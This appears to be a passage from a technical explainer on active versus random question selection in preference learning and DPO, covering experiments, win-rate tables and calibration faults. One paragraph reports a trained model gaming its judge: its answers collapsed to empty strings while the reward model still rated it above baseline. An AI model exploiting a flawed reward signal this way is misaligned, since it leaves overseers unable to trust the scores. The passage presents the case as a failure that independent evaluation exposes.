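To test whether the belief helps select useful questions, the designer runs two learning sessions, one that uses the belief to choose questions actively and one that chooses them at random. Everything else is the same, including the starting answers, the question pool, the kind of belief and the held-out comparisons used for evaluation. The designer repeats both sessions several times because a lucky random selection can easily beat a single active run. The check fails if the two learning curves overlap or if the random one is higher.

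The test should compare active selection with random selection at an equal number of answers, and then at equal computing time. Suppose active selection halves the number of answers needed from 400 to 200, each answer takes ten seconds, and choosing each question actively takes 30 seconds. The random session lasts 67 minutes and the active one 133. With these numbers, active selection saves the person time only if it chooses each question in less than ten seconds, unless it chooses questions in batches or while the person is away.

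Whether active selection beats random selection can depend on the acquisition score. Zhou and Biyik tried information gain, disagreement and entropy with five kinds of belief. Active selection matched or beat random selection for all five only when it used information gain.

### When random selection was hard to beat

The most direct negative result comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested online DPO, where a language model keeps writing new answers and learning from judgements of them. The four models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and each first learned from good example answers. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with 10,000 examples for each.

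For each batch of prompts, the current model generated several candidate answers. The random version picked pairs of these answers at random. The active version kept the prompts whose answers had the highest entropy, then chose the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. Both versions had the same labelling budget and trained for 625 steps. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to GPT-5.

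The table gives a selection of the win rates against the model as it was before DPO, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Judge | Model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Beaver (a safety reward model) | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% |
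| Instruction following | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the evidence that active selection did harm is weaker than the evidence that it brought no general benefit. Active selection looks much worse at equal computing time, because a cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. An hour therefore allows about 20 active cycles or 400 random ones.

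Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may still help by stabilizing fragile models, but their results are mixed. On harmlessness, random selection sometimes ruined Gemma-2B, and its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with Beaver as judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. On instruction following with DeBERTa, however, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

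The paper acknowledges that it tested only one active rule, two sources of prompts and no model above 7 billion parameters, and that the interaction between judge and selection rule needs more study. Another relevant limit is that the active rule had no probability distribution over reward functions. High entropy may only mean that there are many ways to word a good answer. The experiment is therefore evidence against the popular shortcut of using entropy, but much weaker evidence against choosing questions from a Bayesian belief.

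### Why other studies found gains

Two studies that did find gains differ from this one in almost every part of the design.

| | Oh and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Zhao and Jun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | High entropy, then the largest implicit reward difference | Pairs in which one answer could be much better | Pairs whose better answer is still unclear |
| Candidate pool | Answers from the model in training | Answers from 30 language models | A fixed dataset of answer pairs |
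| Model trained | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | A linear head on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model |
| Judge | Reward models and GPT-5 | A large language model | People |
| Separate reward model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit over random | Little or none | Clear | Clear |

The selection rule matters a good deal. Melikidze and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on data from each rule and averaged its scores on four benchmarks, where a difference of 0.008 was large enough to matter. Random pairs raised the average by 0.046, the two new rules raised it by 0.127 and 0.120, and three older rules raised it by only 0.016 to 0.023. One of the older rules picked the most uncertain pair, and the other two tended to compare two strong answers, which gives a weak training signal.

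But Oh and colleagues also chose pairs with large estimated differences, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. The candidate pool probably matters too. Thirty models of different sizes produce answers that really differ in quality, while several answers from one model may be about equally good, in which case a large estimated difference between them is mostly estimation error.

One of Melikidze and colleagues' baselines supports this reading. It always paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and treated the larger model's answer as better. It used no judge and no uncertainty estimates, yet it gave the largest improvement after DPO, 0.137. Much of the benefit in fine-tuning seems to come from strong contrasts between answers, which a designer can sometimes get without a Bayesian belief. When used to train a reward model, however,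 the baseline improved the benchmark score by only 0.100, compared with 0.278 for random pairs and 0.312 and 0.339 for the two new rules.

Oh and colleagues suggest instead that modern language models have already learned so much from pretraining that almost any sample of their answers is informative. This may be part of the explanation, but the 8-billion-parameter model that improved in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments was larger than any that Oh and colleagues tested. Google DeepMind's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also benefited from uncertainty-based selection.

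A separate reward model lets the system estimate how uncertain it is about what the judge wants. It also changes what counts as success, because a reward model has to rank many kinds of answers. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety in the data matters more for this than large differences in quality, which would explain why random pairs did comparatively well.

Their method saves labels but not computation, because it generated answers from all 30 models for every prompt and then discarded most of them. As a next step, they propose choosing which models to query.

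### Decisions and trained policies

Better predictions are useful only if they lead to better choices. In a simulation, the designer knows the true reward function and can compare the actual loss from a recommendation with the loss expected under the belief. In the three-candidate example, the expected loss after two answers was 0.30 points. If the designer simulates many people from the prior and collects the sessions that end with an expected loss of 0.30, the actual losses in those sessions should average 0.30. An average of 0.60 would mean that the system stops too early.

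Zhao and Jun tested decisions with real preference data. Each trained reward model picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks. Their rule beat all five alternatives, including random questions, at every number of labels they tried. Some confidence intervals included zero, so this evidence is weaker than their results on predicting preferences.

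A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) analyses systems that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can request reward labels for some of it. Choosing labels well can shrink only the part of its error bound that comes from uncertainty about rewards. As in IDRL, this uncertainty matters most for behaviour that a good policy is likely to use. The paper's method needed fewer labels across a range of tasks, while competing rules did best mainly on tasks that suited their biases. A designer should therefore test on several kinds of task. The same reasoning may explain why the robots that Zhou and Biyik trained behaved about equally well whichever belief supplied their rewards.

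The final measurement also needs to be partly independent of the judge that supplied the labels. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B was trained on Beaver's labels. Its answers averaged 206 characters at the start, but by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. Beaver still rated the model above its starting version more than 70% of the time. A benchmark, a different judge or a quick look at the answers would have revealed the problem.

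### Common faults and their signs

| Fault | Typical sign | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior too narrow | Ranges miss the true value too often, and losses exceed their predicted size | Exact posterior or simulation |
| Redundant questions | Active selection is no better than random, and the chosen pairs resemble one another | Active against random at equal labels |
| One-peak belief for people who disagree | Predictions are calibrated overall but wrong for each person | Calibration for each person separately |
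| Wrong noise model | The approximation matches the exact posterior, but real answers don't match its predictions | Calibration at different reward differences |

Held-out answers are a poor test of whether a posterior is too narrow. Suppose the belief about a reward difference has a mean of 1 and should have a standard deviation of 1. Halving the standard deviation raises the predicted chance that the person chooses the better option only from 70% to 72%, because most of the uncertainty about a single answer comes from human error. Detecting that change would take about 1,500 predictions, whereas a comparison with the exact posterior shows the error immediately. Severe cases are easier to spot. When Zhou and Biyik gave their filter a wide prior and set it to assume little noise, its predictions improved for a few questions and then steadily got worse.

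Redundant questions can make active selection worse than random. Zhao and Jun built a synthetic problem with 100 pairs and 15 weights, in which 40 pairs were close to a tie and provided nearly the same information. A rule that always picked the pair closest to a predicted tie kept selecting from those 40, gained little information about the others, and did much worse than random selection. On real chatbot data, the same rule improved slowly at first but eventually did almost as well as Zhao and Jun's own method. Counting near-duplicates among the selected questions can reveal this problem before a full comparison does. Melo and colleagues, for example, found repeated prompts in their batches.

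Overall calibration can hide disagreement between people. If half of all tenants choose a quiet street 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, a prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated for the group but off by 40 percentage points for every tenant. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites evidence that preferences vary between people and contexts as a reason to use personal or group-specific reward models. Checking calibration for each person requires several answers from each, so a dataset with one answer per anonymous worker can't support it.

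The noise model can be wrong even if everyone agrees. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as useful for its simple training loss, not because it captures every source of variation in preferences. Suppose a person picks the worse option 10% of the time, however large the difference in reward. With the correct rewards and $\beta = 1$, the Bradley–Terry model predicts the better option with 62% probability when the difference is half a point and 98% when it is four points. The true probability is 90% in both cases. The system is underconfident about close pairs and overconfident about clear ones, and the two errors can partly cancel in an overall average. Raising $\beta$ would improve predictions for the close pairs but worsen them for the clear ones, so the designer has to change the likelihood, for example by adding a fixed chance of a careless answer.
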